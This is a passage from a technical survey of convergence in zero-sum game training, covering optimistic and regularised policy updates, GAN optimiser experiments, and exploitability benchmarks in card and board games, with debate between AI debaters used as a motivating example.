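$$\bar\mu_{t+1}\propto\mu_t^{1-h\alpha}e^{hM\bar\nu_t},\qquad \bar\nu_{t+1}\propto\nu_t^{1-h\alpha}e^{-hM^\top\bar\mu_t},$$

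and its real step is the same as above. Both rules look ahead only for the payoffs and compute the entropy term at the original policy, which keeps the formulas short. Without entropy, the predictive update near the centre of the hidden-flaw game is the extragradient rule from before with step size $h/2$.

For both rules, the KL divergence from the equilibrium $\zeta^*$ to the current pair of policies $\zeta_t$ satisfies

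$$\mathrm{KL}(\zeta^*\|\zeta_t)\le(1-h\alpha)^t\,\mathrm{KL}(\zeta^*\|\zeta_0).$$

The paper proves this rate for the implicit step, which would use the opponent's next policy. The practical rules need smaller steps. If $m$ is the largest absolute payoff, the step size can be at most $1/(\alpha+2m)$ for the predictive update and the smaller of $1/(2\alpha+2m)$ and $1/(4m)$ for the optimistic rule. With $m=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, these limits are 0.48 and 0.25, and at those step sizes the proven bound on the divergence halves every 14 and 27 steps respectively. The predictive update evaluates payoffs twice per step, so both rules need about the same number of payoff evaluations to halve the bound.

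The number of actions hardly matters. Players who start from uniform policies need at most

$$\frac1{h\alpha}\log\frac{\log|\mathcal A|+\log|\mathcal B|}{\epsilon}$$

steps to bring the divergence down to $\epsilon$, where $|\mathcal A|$ and $|\mathcal B|$ are the numbers of actions. In the same example, going from a thousand to a million actions per player adds about 15 steps to the predictive update's bound. If the players have different entropy weights, the smaller weight sets the rate.

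Papers on policies usually call the primal-dual gap the **duality gap**. To bring the duality gap of the *original* game below $\epsilon$, Cen, Wei and Chi set $\alpha$ proportional to $\epsilon$. The players then need on the order of $m/\epsilon$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, whether or not the equilibrium is unique.

This does not contradict the proof that unregularised optimistic multiplicative weights can take arbitrarily long even with two actions, because entropy regularisation makes the rule gradually discount old payoffs. In the earlier example of an action that falls behind for 1,000 steps, the plain entropy-regularised step with $\alpha=0.1$ lets the log-odds against it reach only 1 instead of 10. After the payoffs reverse, the log-odds return to zero in 69 steps instead of 1,000. Old payoffs affect the policy for roughly $1/(h\alpha)$ steps, so their influence lasts longer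 as $\alpha$ shrinks.

### Games with several moves

A debate has several turns, and each speech changes what the other side can usefully reply. The standard model for this is a *Markov game*, in which the players' actions determine both the reward and the next state. In a debate, the state would be the transcript so far, and a debater waiting for its turn would have a single dummy action.

Cen, Wei and Chi treat each state as a matrix game. They combine immediate rewards with estimates of later value, solve the matrix game at every state with one of the two rules, use the results to improve the estimates, and repeat. If a reward one move later counts for $\gamma$ times as much, the total number of steps to a duality gap of $\epsilon$ is of order

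$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon}$$

up to logarithms.

*Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Cen, Chi and colleagues, 2022) removes the nested loops by taking an optimistic policy step at every iteration and updating the value estimates more slowly. In a game with $H$ moves, the last iterate reaches the regularised equilibrium to within $\epsilon$ in about $(H^2/\alpha)\log(1/\epsilon)$ iterations, and a Nash equilibrium of the original game to within $\epsilon$ in about $H^3/\epsilon$ iterations. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2023) gets the same $1/\epsilon$ dependence with more than two players, provided that they interact in pairs and their payoffs sum to zero.

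All these figures count iterations, and one iteration updates the policy in every state. The theorems are *tabular*, meaning each state has its own list of probabilities that can change without affecting any other state. They also assume full feedback, so at each iteration a player receives the exact expected payoff of every action against its opponent's policy, though it doesn't need to see that policy or the payoff matrix. A debater would need its exact chance of winning with every possible speech after every possible transcript, averaged over its opponent's possible replies.

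### Regularisation without optimism

Entropy does part of the work in these theorems, and the earlier limit on the step size of gradient descent-ascent shows how far it gets alone. The payoff

$$xy+\frac b2\left(x^2-y^2\right),$$

pulls both players towards the centre with strength $b$. Its game Jacobian has eigenvalues $b\pm i$, so plain simultaneous steps converge exactly when

$$h<\frac{2b}{1+b^2}.$$

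For $b=0.1$ the limit is about 0.198, so ordinary descent-ascent converges without look-ahead. In the hidden-flaw game, a KL penalty of weight $\alpha$ towards a fair coin corresponds to $b=2\alpha$ near the centre.

It converges slowly, though. The best step size is $b/(1+b^2)$, which divides the squared distance by $1+b^2$ at each step. With $b=0.1$ the players need 139 steps to halve their distance from equilibrium, while extragradient with $h=0.5$ needs four.

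**Magnetic mirror descent** is the policy version of this remedy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, define it as

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\,q_t(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\rho)-\frac1h\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t),$$

where $\rho$ is a fixed reference policy, the *magnet*. One penalty keeps the policy near the magnet and the other keeps it near its previous value. With a finite list of actions the solution is

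$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\left[\pi_t\,\rho^{h\alpha}e^{hq_t}\right]^{1/(1+h\alpha)}.$$

If the magnet is uniform, this is the entropy-regularised step from Cen, Wei and Chi without the trial step, at step size $h/(1+h\alpha)$. Applied directly to parameters with squared distance in place of KL, magnetic mirror descent becomes

$$\theta_{t+1}=\frac{\theta_t+h\alpha\zeta-h\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t)}{1+h\alpha},$$

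where $\zeta$ is a fixed vector of reference parameters and $\mathcal L$ is the loss.

Sokota and colleagues prove that in convex-concave games the divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least $1+h\alpha$ per step if $h\le\alpha/L^2$, where $L$ bounds how fast the unregularised gradient can change. This guarantee can't be improved for the payoff $xy$ with the magnet at the centre. The largest step it allows there, $h=\alpha$, is also the best one, and it shrinks the divergence by a factor of exactly $1+h\alpha$.

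Optimism helps by allowing a larger step. With payoffs no larger than 1 and $\alpha=0.01$, magnetic mirror descent may need 10,000 steps to reduce the divergence by a factor of $e$, while the predictive update needs at most 201. The proofs still support using an optimistic step when the KL penalty is weak, but it helps less if the trainer uses a strong penalty anyway.

Sokota and colleagues prove convergence in games with several moves when each player updates the probabilities of whole sequences of its own actions. Reinforcement learning normally updates each decision separately, using the expected payoff from that point on. They report convergence in experiments with these separate updates but do not prove it.

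### The price of a fixed reference

A fair coin is the right reference in the hidden-flaw game. Suppose instead that the prover's reference policy puts the flaw in the first step 80 per cent of the time, so that its pull is towards $x=0.3$, while the verifier's reference is still a fair coin. With $b=0.1$ the players settle at

$$x\approx0.003,\qquad y\approx0.030.$$

The prover ends up almost unbiased, but the verifier now checks the first step 53 per cent of the time, which is just enough to cancel the prover's pull toward the reference. In general, the distance from the old equilibrium to the new one is $b/\sqrt{1+b^2}$ times the distance from the old equilibrium to the reference, so a stronger pull speeds up convergence but moves the new equilibrium further from the old one.

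*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) bounds how exploitable regularisation can leave a policy. If the reference policy gives every action a probability of at least $\epsilon$ and the game lasts $T$ moves, the exploitability at the regularised equilibrium is at most $\alpha T|\log\epsilon|$. The bound is useful for short games with few actions. For a transcript of 500 tokens, with each token counted as a move, $\alpha=0.01$ and a reference policy that gives every token at least a one-in-a-million chance, the bound is 69. That is uninformative if the payoff is a probability of winning, because exploitability then can't exceed 1.

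### Moving the reference

Reducing $\alpha$ during training is one way to recover the original equilibrium. In the 2023 paper's experiments on a modified game of rock-paper-scissors, exploitability levelled off above zero with a constant $\alpha$ and fell towards zero when $\alpha$ decreased. Without optimism, however, a smaller $\alpha$ requires smaller steps.

Another way is to keep the regularisation strong and change the reference policy. In Regularised Nash Dynamics, the trainer periodically resets the reference to the current policy and solves the new regularised game from there. According to *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026), the successive solutions converge to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, while magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet has convergence guarantees only for a quantal response equilibrium.

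Resetting the reference works on $xy$ because solving the regularised game moves the players from the reference to a point only $b/\sqrt{1+b^2}$ times as far from the true equilibrium. This move is exactly a proximal point step with step size $1/b$. Extragradient approximates that implicit step with one look-ahead, whereas a moving reference approximates it with a series of ordinary steps.

The trainer doesn't need to solve each regularised game exactly. If $b=1$, $h=0.5$ and the trainer resets the reference after every five simultaneous steps, each round of five multiplies the distance by 0.625, so the players halve it in about seven steps. Extragradient at $h=0.5$ also takes about seven steps, but computes two gradients in each. If the trainer resets the reference after every step or every second step, the players spiral outwards again, because the reference is never far enough behind to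 pull them back.

In language-model training, trainers often also use the reference to keep the model's text close to that of the original model. Resetting the reference lets the text drift further from the original.

### Learning from sampled rewards

Under *bandit feedback*, a player observes only the reward of the action it took. *The Harder Path* (2026) notes that last-iterate results for this setting are scarce, partly because general theorems about noisy gradients often assume conditions that matrix games don't meet. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* proves that, in two-player zero-sum matrix games, the last iterate of a version of optimistic multiplicative weights converges to equilibrium at a rate of $T^{-1/5}$.

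*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves the best rate for Markov games among the results it compares. The players learn from one continuous run of play, without seeing each other's actions, and with high probability the duality gap of their current policies falls like $t^{-1/4}$ at every round $t$. The previous result under the same feedback and assumptions had an exponent of just under $1/9$. Halving the gap therefore takes 16 times as many samples, down from more than 500 times as many.

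Zhang's policy update has the form of magnetic mirror descent, and uses neither a trial step nor the previous gradient. It replaces the entropy with a *log barrier*, $-\sum_a\log\pi(a)$, which rises steeply as any probability approaches zero. This discourages small probabilities, which make payoff estimates very noisy because the estimate for an action divides the observed reward by the probability of choosing that action. The algorithm lowers the regularisation gradually, and more slowly when its estimates of future value lag behind.

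A rough calculation on the hidden-flaw game gives the same exponent. A pull of strength $b$ towards a wrong reference leaves an error of order $b$. Sampling noise keeps the squared distance near $s^2h/2b$, so reducing the distance to order $b$ requires a step size $h$ of order $b^3$. Each step removes a fraction of about $hb$ of the remaining distance, so the players need about $1/b^4$ steps, and the error after $t$ steps is of order $t^{-1/4}$. Zhang's step sizes scale the same way, with the policy step proportional to the cube of the regularisation strength when regularisation is weak.

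Debaters see what their opponents wrote, so they have more information than Zhang's players. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) studies matrix games in which players also see their opponents' actions, and argues that this makes payoffs easier to estimate and reduces the need to explore.

The theorem closest to ordinary policy-gradient training is in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024). It concerns games such as poker, where a player may not know everything that has happened. The method samples one complete play of the game per iteration and updates only the decisions that came up in it. Earlier methods usually weight a sampled payoff by the inverse of the probability of reaching that point in the game, which can be enormous.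 Liu and colleagues avoid these weights by changing the regulariser so that its strength at each decision depends on how likely both players are to reach that decision.

Their update is regularised and optimistic. With step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, at least one of the $T$ iterates comes within a divergence of order $1/\sqrt T$ of the regularised equilibrium. This is *best-iterate* convergence, and the theorem doesn't identify the iterate. Liu and colleagues suggest computing exploitability regularly to find it. This is practical in a small card game, but with a debater it would mean training a strong new opponent against every checkpoint.

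### From tables to transcripts

Zhang's bound grows in proportion to the total number of actions. If every token is an action and each player has a vocabulary of 100,000, the factor $(A+B)t^{-1/4}$ falls below 1 only after $1.6\times10^{21}$ samples, even ignoring the bound's other terms. The theorem also assumes that play reaches every state within a bounded expected time, whatever policies the players follow. A debate whose states are transcripts can't satisfy this condition, because a debater can avoid any transcript by never writing that transcript's first word.

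Full-feedback theorems avoid both problems by assuming exact payoffs, which a trainer would have to estimate. More samples would improve the estimates, but the theorems also assume a tabular policy, and a neural network is not one. The network uses the same parameters after every transcript, so an update that makes one reply more likely also changes the replies to other transcripts. For a tabular policy, the natural policy gradient adds $hq(a)$ to each logit separately, but for a network it makes the closest change that the shared parameters allow. None of the theorems above bounds the resulting error.

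## Experiments with generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) became the main test of the four rules because they were hard to train and because backpropagation through the discriminator gives the generator its gradient without policy-gradient estimates. The experiments below date from 2017 to 2022 and use small networks, and none involves a current image generator.

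### Mixtures of Gaussians

The simplest tests replace images with points drawn from several narrow clusters. Under ordinary training, the generator often covers only a few clusters (*mode collapse*), then moves to others once the discriminator learns to reject its points (*mode hopping*). Mode hopping resembles the chase in the hidden-flaw game. The experimenter knows the true distribution, so a plot of the generator's samples shows whether the hopping has stopped.

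Mescheder and colleagues trained two small networks for 20,000 steps on data from eight clusters arranged in a circle. They used RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. With simultaneous steps, the generator jumped between clusters and never settled. With consensus optimization at weight 10, it converged smoothly to the target distribution.

They also computed the eigenvalues of the game Jacobian before and after training. Near the end point, most eigenvalues of the original game were very close to the imaginary axis, which means rotation with little damping. The eigenvalues of the corrected update were further towards the stable side. This shift is weak evidence because it largely follows from the formula, which replaces $J$ with $J+\gamma J^\top J$ at a fixed point. The result for the original game is more informative, since the method does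 not force a trained GAN to have eigenvalues near the imaginary axis.

SGA's designers tested it on data with 16 clusters in a four-by-four grid, using six layers of 384 units in each network. Simultaneous steps led to mode collapse and later to mode hopping. SGA had reached the correct distribution by iteration 8,000, and slightly sooner with the alignment test. Consensus optimization did about as well. The designers chose learning rates by looking at samples from iteration 8,000, and they also used samples from that iteration to compare the methods.

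*Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* repeats this test for extragradient, with the same grid and network size and at least 20,000 iterations. RMSProp collapsed or oscillated throughout, as did Adam, the most common optimiser for GANs. Adding an extragradient step to either optimiser greatly reduced the oscillation.

The most direct evidence of convergence comes from an easier problem, in which Berard and colleagues trained a GAN on two clusters in one dimension, using all 10,000 data points at every step. The length of the game gradient became and stayed small under extragradient, but kept fluctuating widely under gradient descent. Full batches remove most of the sampling noise, so this experiment doesn't test whether extragradient still converges when gradients are noisy.

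### Consensus optimization on images

Mescheder and colleagues also trained GANs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. They used a standard convolutional design called DCGAN but removed batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using their statistics over the current batch. Without batch normalisation, this design is hard to train with ordinary gradient steps, but consensus optimization trained it successfully, and both players' losses stayed almost constant. They acknowledge that their theory does not explain the near-constant losses.

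The measure of image quality was the Inception Score, which is high when a pretrained classifier is confident about the label of each generated image and the labels vary across images. Consensus optimization scored slightly higher than alternating steps on a network with three convolutional layers and much higher on one with four. However, only the alternating baseline used batch normalisation, so the networks differed as well as the update rules. Consensus optimization struggled to train the standard four-layer DCGAN with batch normalisation.

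Consensus optimization also needed tuning. In the learning-rate experiments, the penalty weight $\gamma$ was 0.1 for the three-layer network and 10 for the four-layer one. The method was less stable in deeper networks, where gradients can have very different scales and a single penalty doesn't suit them all.

Mescheder and colleagues tested whether the method works only because the penalty smooths the discriminator, in which case the generator wouldn't need it. They removed the penalty from the generator's loss and kept it in the discriminator's. This version succeeded with batch normalisation, where the full method failed, but usually did worse elsewhere.

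The ablation can't separate smoothing from cancelled rotation, because a penalty on one player also damps rotation. In the hidden-flaw game, suppose only the verifier uses the correction, with weight 1:

$$x'=x-hy,\qquad y'=(1-h)y+hx.$$

The update matrix has determinant $1-h+h^2$ and a complex pair of eigenvalues, so at $h=0.1$ each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.91 on average. With the correction on both players, the factor is 0.82. The one-sided version therefore converges about half as fast, which would fit its weaker results on most networks even if rotation were the only problem.

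### Optimistic Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient $g_t$ and one of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2.$$

An ordinary Adam step is $-h\,m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. The average $m_t$ provides momentum, and dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ gives each parameter its own scale. **Optimistic Adam**, which Daskalakis and colleagues introduced, applies the optimistic rule to these steps:

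$$w_{t+1}=w_t-2h\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}+h\frac{m_{t-1}}{\sqrt{v_{t-1}}}.$$

(Both versions also correct the averages for having started at zero, which matters only in the first few steps.)

Optimistic Adam was tested on CIFAR-10 with a Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator outputs an unbounded score and a gradient penalty keeps the slope of that score near 1. Such GANs are usually trained with five discriminator steps for each generator step. Over 30 epochs and 35 runs, optimistic Adam with one discriminator step reached higher Inception Scores than Adam with five. In a preliminary comparison, Adam with one discriminator step did badly.

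The two finalists' generators took different numbers of training steps. If an epoch means one pass of the 50,000 training images through the discriminator, 30 epochs at a batch size of 64 contain about 23,400 discriminator steps. The optimistic generator takes the same number of steps, while the baseline generator takes about 4,700. The extra training can't fully explain the optimistic method's better result, because Adam with one discriminator step per generator step also had it and still did badly.

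Adam's momentum is a more serious confound. Ignoring changes in $v_t$, the optimistic step uses

$$2m_t-m_{t-1}=2(1-\beta_1)g_t+(2\beta_1-1)m_{t-1}.$$

Daskalakis and colleagues set $\beta_1=0.5$ for every method. At that value the second term is zero and the expression equals $g_t$, so the optimistic correction cancels the momentum exactly. The update is then close to Adam with no momentum and no optimism. The change in $v_t$ adds a small term, which with their $\beta_2=0.9$ is at most about 12 per cent of the previous step, unless the gradient is more than twice its recent typical size.

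In the hidden-flaw game, with small simultaneous steps and a fixed scale, momentum of 0.5 makes the squared distance from equilibrium grow by about $3h^2$ per step, compared with $h^2$ without momentum. Optimistic Adam at $\beta_1=0.5$ therefore still spirals outwards, though more slowly than Adam. By the same calculation, the optimistic version converges only if $\beta_1$ is below one third. The CIFAR-10 result is a reason to avoid positive momentum in GAN training, as Gidel and colleagues also recommend, but it is only weak evidence for optimistic updates.

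The same paper has a better test, on DNA sequences. Daskalakis and colleagues drew 40,000 sequences of six nucleotides from a known distribution, so they could measure the KL divergence between the generator's distribution and the true one. They trained 50 models for each optimiser and learning rate. When they selected models by the discriminator's loss on held-out data, the optimistic rule without Adam achieved lower divergence than stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum or an adaptive step size. Selecting the last epoch instead favoured optimistic Adam.

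In both DNA comparisons, the optimistic rule worked better with one discriminator step per generator step than with five. Daskalakis and colleagues had expected this, because the generator's next gradient is harder to predict when the discriminator takes five steps between generator updates. The sequences are short and the networks small, but the experiment measures distance from the true distribution instead of scoring the samples with a classifier.

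### Extragradient Adam

Extragradient Adam uses Adam steps for both the trial step and the real step. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* compares it with ordinary Adam on Wasserstein GANs, using a version that keeps separate running averages for the two steps because this worked better in practice. On CIFAR-10, over eight random seeds, the extragradient version scored consistently better after a warm-up period on both Inception Score and Fréchet distance, which compares the statistics of a classifier's internal features on generated and real images. On CelebA, the paper compares the generated faces visually.

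Momentum can't explain this result, because both methods used $\beta_1=0$. Extragradient had up to twice the computation, because it computes two gradients per iteration and both methods had the same limit of 200,000 iterations. But ordinary Adam's scores noticeably fell later in training, so more iterations at the same learning rate would probably not have helped it, though a lower learning rate might have.

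The baseline matters too. In the extragradient experiment, ordinary Adam took one discriminator step per generator step, with a learning rate of 0.0001, $\beta_2=0.9$ and a batch size of 64. Daskalakis and colleagues used the same settings for optimistic Adam, which at $\beta_1=0.5$ is nearly Adam without momentum. Apart from the network design and the weight of the gradient penalty, the optimistic Adam that won their CIFAR-10 experiment is therefore almost the same method as the ordinary Adam that lost to extragradient. The two results don't contradict each other, but the extragradient experiment is better evidence that a look-ahead step helps once momentum is gone.

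Extragradient also works with optimisers other than Adam. In *On Scaled Methods for Saddle Point Problems*, Beznosikov, Alanov and colleagues (2022) tested an extra step and negative momentum on GANs with four ways of scaling the gradient. Two were the familiar methods from Adam and RMSProp. The other two, AdaHessian and OASIS, scale each parameter's gradient using an estimate of curvature. The researchers conclude that these less common scalings also suit GANs.

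They also point out that most earlier papers proved convergence for an unscaled method and then added its extra step to Adam without further justification. Their version uses the same scaling for the trial and real steps, which makes each update an ordinary extragradient step in rescaled coordinates. They prove convergence results for it, but outside convex-concave games the bound includes a noise term that shrinks only with larger batches. That term is also inversely proportional to the smallest scale factor the optimiser allows, which is commonly about $10^{-8}$ in Adam.

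### Gradient penalties alongside the rules

The CIFAR-10 experiments with optimistic and extragradient Adam kept the Wasserstein GAN's gradient penalty, so they measured what the new update rules add to a penalty, not whether the rules can replace one. This penalty behaves differently from the Dirac-GAN's stabilising penalty, which has a target slope of zero.

Daskalakis and colleagues simulated a case where the difference is easy to see. The generator shifts a cloud of random points by $\theta$ to match data with mean $v$, and the discriminator scores a point by a linear function with weights $w$. The expected payoff is

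$$\langle w,\ v-\theta\rangle,$$

which is the hidden-flaw game in several dimensions, with its equilibrium at $\theta=v$ and $w=0$. The Wasserstein penalty subtracts $\lambda(|w|-1)^2$ from the discriminator's payoff. It pushes the discriminator's weights towards length 1, although the equilibrium of the original game needs length 0.

In their simulations, gradient descent kept cycling with this penalty, with Nesterov momentum, and with up to 15 discriminator steps per generator step. Extra discriminator steps shrank the cycle the most. The optimistic rule converged without any of these additions. It also converged with noisy gradients if the batches were large enough.

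### Rotation measured in trained GANs

Berard and colleagues tested whether the rotation in toy games also occurs in GANs that produce good images. They used the standard GAN loss and the Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty, and trained on the two-cluster mixture, MNIST handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10.

Their *path-angle* needs only first derivatives. They draw a straight line from the initial parameters to the best ones found in training, extend it slightly, and calculate the cosine of the angle between the line and the game gradient at each point. If the players are only attracted to the end point, the cosine changes sign abruptly there. If they only rotate around it, the gradient is at right angles to the line except close to the end point, where the cosine has a bump. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Berard and colleagues found a bump combined with a sign change, which means the players are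 both attracted to the end point and rotate around it. The eigenvalues with large imaginary parts mentioned earlier come from the same end points.

The complex eigenvalues clustered near the imaginary axis with the standard loss, but spread towards the stable side with the Wasserstein loss and penalty. Berard and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the Wasserstein version performed slightly better.

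They then checked whether the end points were local Nash equilibria, where the Hessian of each player's loss has no negative eigenvalues. The generator's Hessian had significant negative eigenvalues in every case they examined, which means the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss. On CIFAR-10 with the standard loss, the discriminator was also at a saddle point of its own loss. The GANs had good image scores and most of the end points appeared stable, but the end points were not local Nash equilibria.

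The centre of the earlier game with payoff $xy-0.05x^2-0.1y^2$ is a point of this kind. Berard and colleagues compare the situation to a ball on a saddle that rotates fast enough to stop the ball from rolling off.

The finding also puts these GANs outside the available guarantees. The convergence theorems in *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems*, and those of Beznosikov and colleagues for games that are not convex-concave, require some point $w^*$ with

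$$\langle\xi(w),\,w-w^*\rangle\ge0\quad\text{for all }w.$$

At a fixed point with an invertible Jacobian, the condition can hold only if $w^*$ is that point. But the left-hand side becomes negative if the generator then moves a short distance along a direction of negative curvature while the discriminator stays fixed. The condition therefore fails for these GANs if the measured end points are stable fixed points.

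However, the eigenvalues describe the raw game gradient, which Adam rescales, and at a saddle this rescaling can change whether the point is stable. The centre of the payoff above is stable when both players have the same learning rate, because the sum of the two eigenvalues is $0.2-0.1=0.1$. If the prover's learning rate is four times the verifier's, the sum becomes $0.2-0.4=-0.2$, and the same point is unstable. In the MNIST runs with the standard loss, the generator's learning rate was four times the discriminator's. Adam also scales each parameter separately, which changes the spectrum further. The published eigenvalues therefore establish that the game rotates, but they are less reliable evidence of whether training would stay at the end point.

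### From image scores to cancelled rotation

None of the image experiments measured whether the update rules designed to cancel rotation did so along the training path, so better images don't establish that they did. The eigenvalues reported by Berard and colleagues came mainly from GANs trained with extragradient Adam, and they still showed strong rotation. This is expected because the game Jacobian depends on the losses and the current parameters, and a new update rule changes only how the players move through the same game.

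Extragradient Adam gave slightly better Inception Scores than ordinary Adam, which sometimes ended at unstable points. The rotation observed with the two optimisers was very similar. On MNIST they also used different momentum, with $\beta_1=0.9$ for extragradient Adam and 0.5 for Adam, so the small difference in scores can't be attributed to the extra step alone.

Inception Score is a weak measure of how close a generator is to equilibrium. It never compares the generated images with real ones. With ten classes the maximum score is 10, which a generator could reach by memorising one clear image of each class. Berard and colleagues report that real MNIST digits score 9.9 under their classifier, so such a generator could outscore the real data. Fréchet distance would catch this failure, but it also measures only the output. A generator's images can improve because the optimiser suits its layers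 better, even if the players circle as much as before.

Averaging the generator's weights over recent steps can improve the images without any change to training. Suppose two players circle an equilibrium at a constant distance, turning by 0.1 radians per step. A running average that gives each new set of parameters a weight of 0.001 will eventually circle at 1 per cent of that distance. In a neural network, this works only if the parameters stay close enough together for the averaged network to work well. Because averaging can improve the images under either update rule, a fair comparison should score both rules with and without it.

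To isolate the effect of cancelling rotation, an experiment would need to compare two update rules with the same momentum, discriminator schedule, number of gradient evaluations and tuning budget. It would also need to record the path of the parameters as well as the generated images. The extragradient comparison on CIFAR-10 controls for momentum and the discriminator schedule, and the small two-cluster experiment tracks the game gradient directly.

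## Exploitability measured in card and board games

In card and board games small enough for a computer to search completely, researchers can measure the distance from equilibrium exactly. They fix one player's policy and work backwards from the end of the game, finding the opponent's best action at every decision given only what the opponent can see there. They then swap the roles and repeat. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) defines exploitability as what such an opponent wins on average if it plays each side half the time, which is half the duality gap. In a board game where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, exploitability is 0 at equilibrium and 1 if the opponent wins every game from either side.

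### Seven algorithms in five large games

Because policy-gradient players can cycle, many researchers assumed that ordinary policy-gradient methods would fail in games with hidden information, and they built specialised alternatives. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms:

| Algorithm | Approach |
|---|---|
| NFSP | Fictitious play: train against the average of all past policies |
| PSRO | Double oracle: find an equilibrium mixture of past policies, then add a best response to it |
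| ESCHER | Regret minimisation: favour actions that would have done better so far |
| R-NaD | Regularised Nash Dynamics with neural networks |
| PPO | Policy gradient with a limit on how far each update can usefully move an action's probability |
| PPG | PPO with a separate training phase for its value estimates |
| MMD | Magnetic mirror descent, implemented as PPO plus a KL penalty towards the previous policy |

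The five games were Liar's Dice and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million information states, the situations a player can distinguish. Leduc poker, a common benchmark for exact exploitability, has 936.

Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random hyperparameter settings with three seeds each for every combination of game and algorithm, for a total of 5,250 runs of 10 million steps each. They then reran the five best settings for each combination with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because the best of 50 settings owes part of its result to luck. Most hyperparameters ranged from one-eighth to eight times their default values, and all the algorithms used the same network size.

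PPO, PPG and MMD did best and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was not competitive in any game. In the four board games, PSRO's median exploitability across settings was 0.99 or 1, so a best-responding opponent won nearly every game.

The winners were still far from equilibrium. In a check against the original MMD code, approximate exploitability after 10 million steps was about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. A regret-minimisation solver that stores a separate strategy for every information state and searches the whole game reached 0.0004 and 0.001, respectively.

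Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled which family is best. They tested only one algorithm each from the fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimisation families, and four of their games are similar. Preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving beyond 10 million steps. Ordinary 3-by-3 Dark Hex is also a poor test of cycling, because the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins and so doesn't need to randomise at equilibrium.

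### The entropy coefficient

For the three generic policy-gradient methods, the weight on the entropy bonus had a large effect. Average exploitability was lowest with weights between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven popular reinforcement-learning libraries set PPO's default weight between 0 and 0.01, which may explain why earlier papers found PPO to be a weak baseline. How the update size is limited seems to matter much less, since PPO and MMD differ mainly in this and performed about equally.

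The policy-gradient methods had some advantage because their default weight of 0.05 came from earlier work on MMD in similar games. But the other methods' defaults weren't arbitrary either. NFSP's came from Leduc poker, and many of ESCHER's came from Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a larger version of Dark Hex.

These weights are not directly comparable with $\alpha$ in the theorems, because the PPO code rescales the *advantages* (estimates of how much better each action did than expected) to have a standard deviation of 1. If their original standard deviation is 0.5, an entropy weight of 0.1 acts like $\alpha=0.05$ in units of payoff.

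The lowest entropy weight in the sweep was 0.05 divided by 8, or about 0.006, so Rudolph and colleagues compared weak entropy regularisation with strong but never tested training without it.

### Regularising towards a moving average

An entropy bonus pulls towards every action equally, including bad ones. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, replace the uniform reference with a copy of the network whose parameters follow the trained network's at a distance:

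$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow(1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\tau\,\theta.$$

A KL penalty keeps the current policy close to this copy. As the policy abandons a bad action, the reference gradually abandons it too.

The hidden-flaw game shows why this can damp rotation. Suppose each player's loss includes a pull of strength 1 towards a running average of its own parameter, with $h=0.1$ and $\tau=0.05$. After the first few steps, the squared distance from equilibrium falls by about 3 per cent per step, compared with 1 per cent for extragradient. The pull vanishes once the players stop moving, so it doesn't shift the equilibrium.

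Maidment and colleagues compared their method with PPO using an entropy bonus, under two schedules for reducing the bonus. They started with three small games: rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, four-card Goofspiel (a bidding game) and Kuhn poker. They then added a forfeit action that is always worse than playing on. After that, they made players navigate a grid to carry out each move, and players who failed to reach a target square forfeited. Both modifications come from *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026).

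Tuning covered 700 settings for each method, with three seeds per setting. The table gives mean exploitability over 24 seeds, using whichever entropy schedule did better in each game.

| Game | Entropy bonus | EMAgnet, last iterate | EMAgnet, moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
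| Rock-paper-scissors, forfeit | 0.338 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Goofspiel, forfeit | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Kuhn poker, forfeit | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, grid | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel, grid | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker, grid | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

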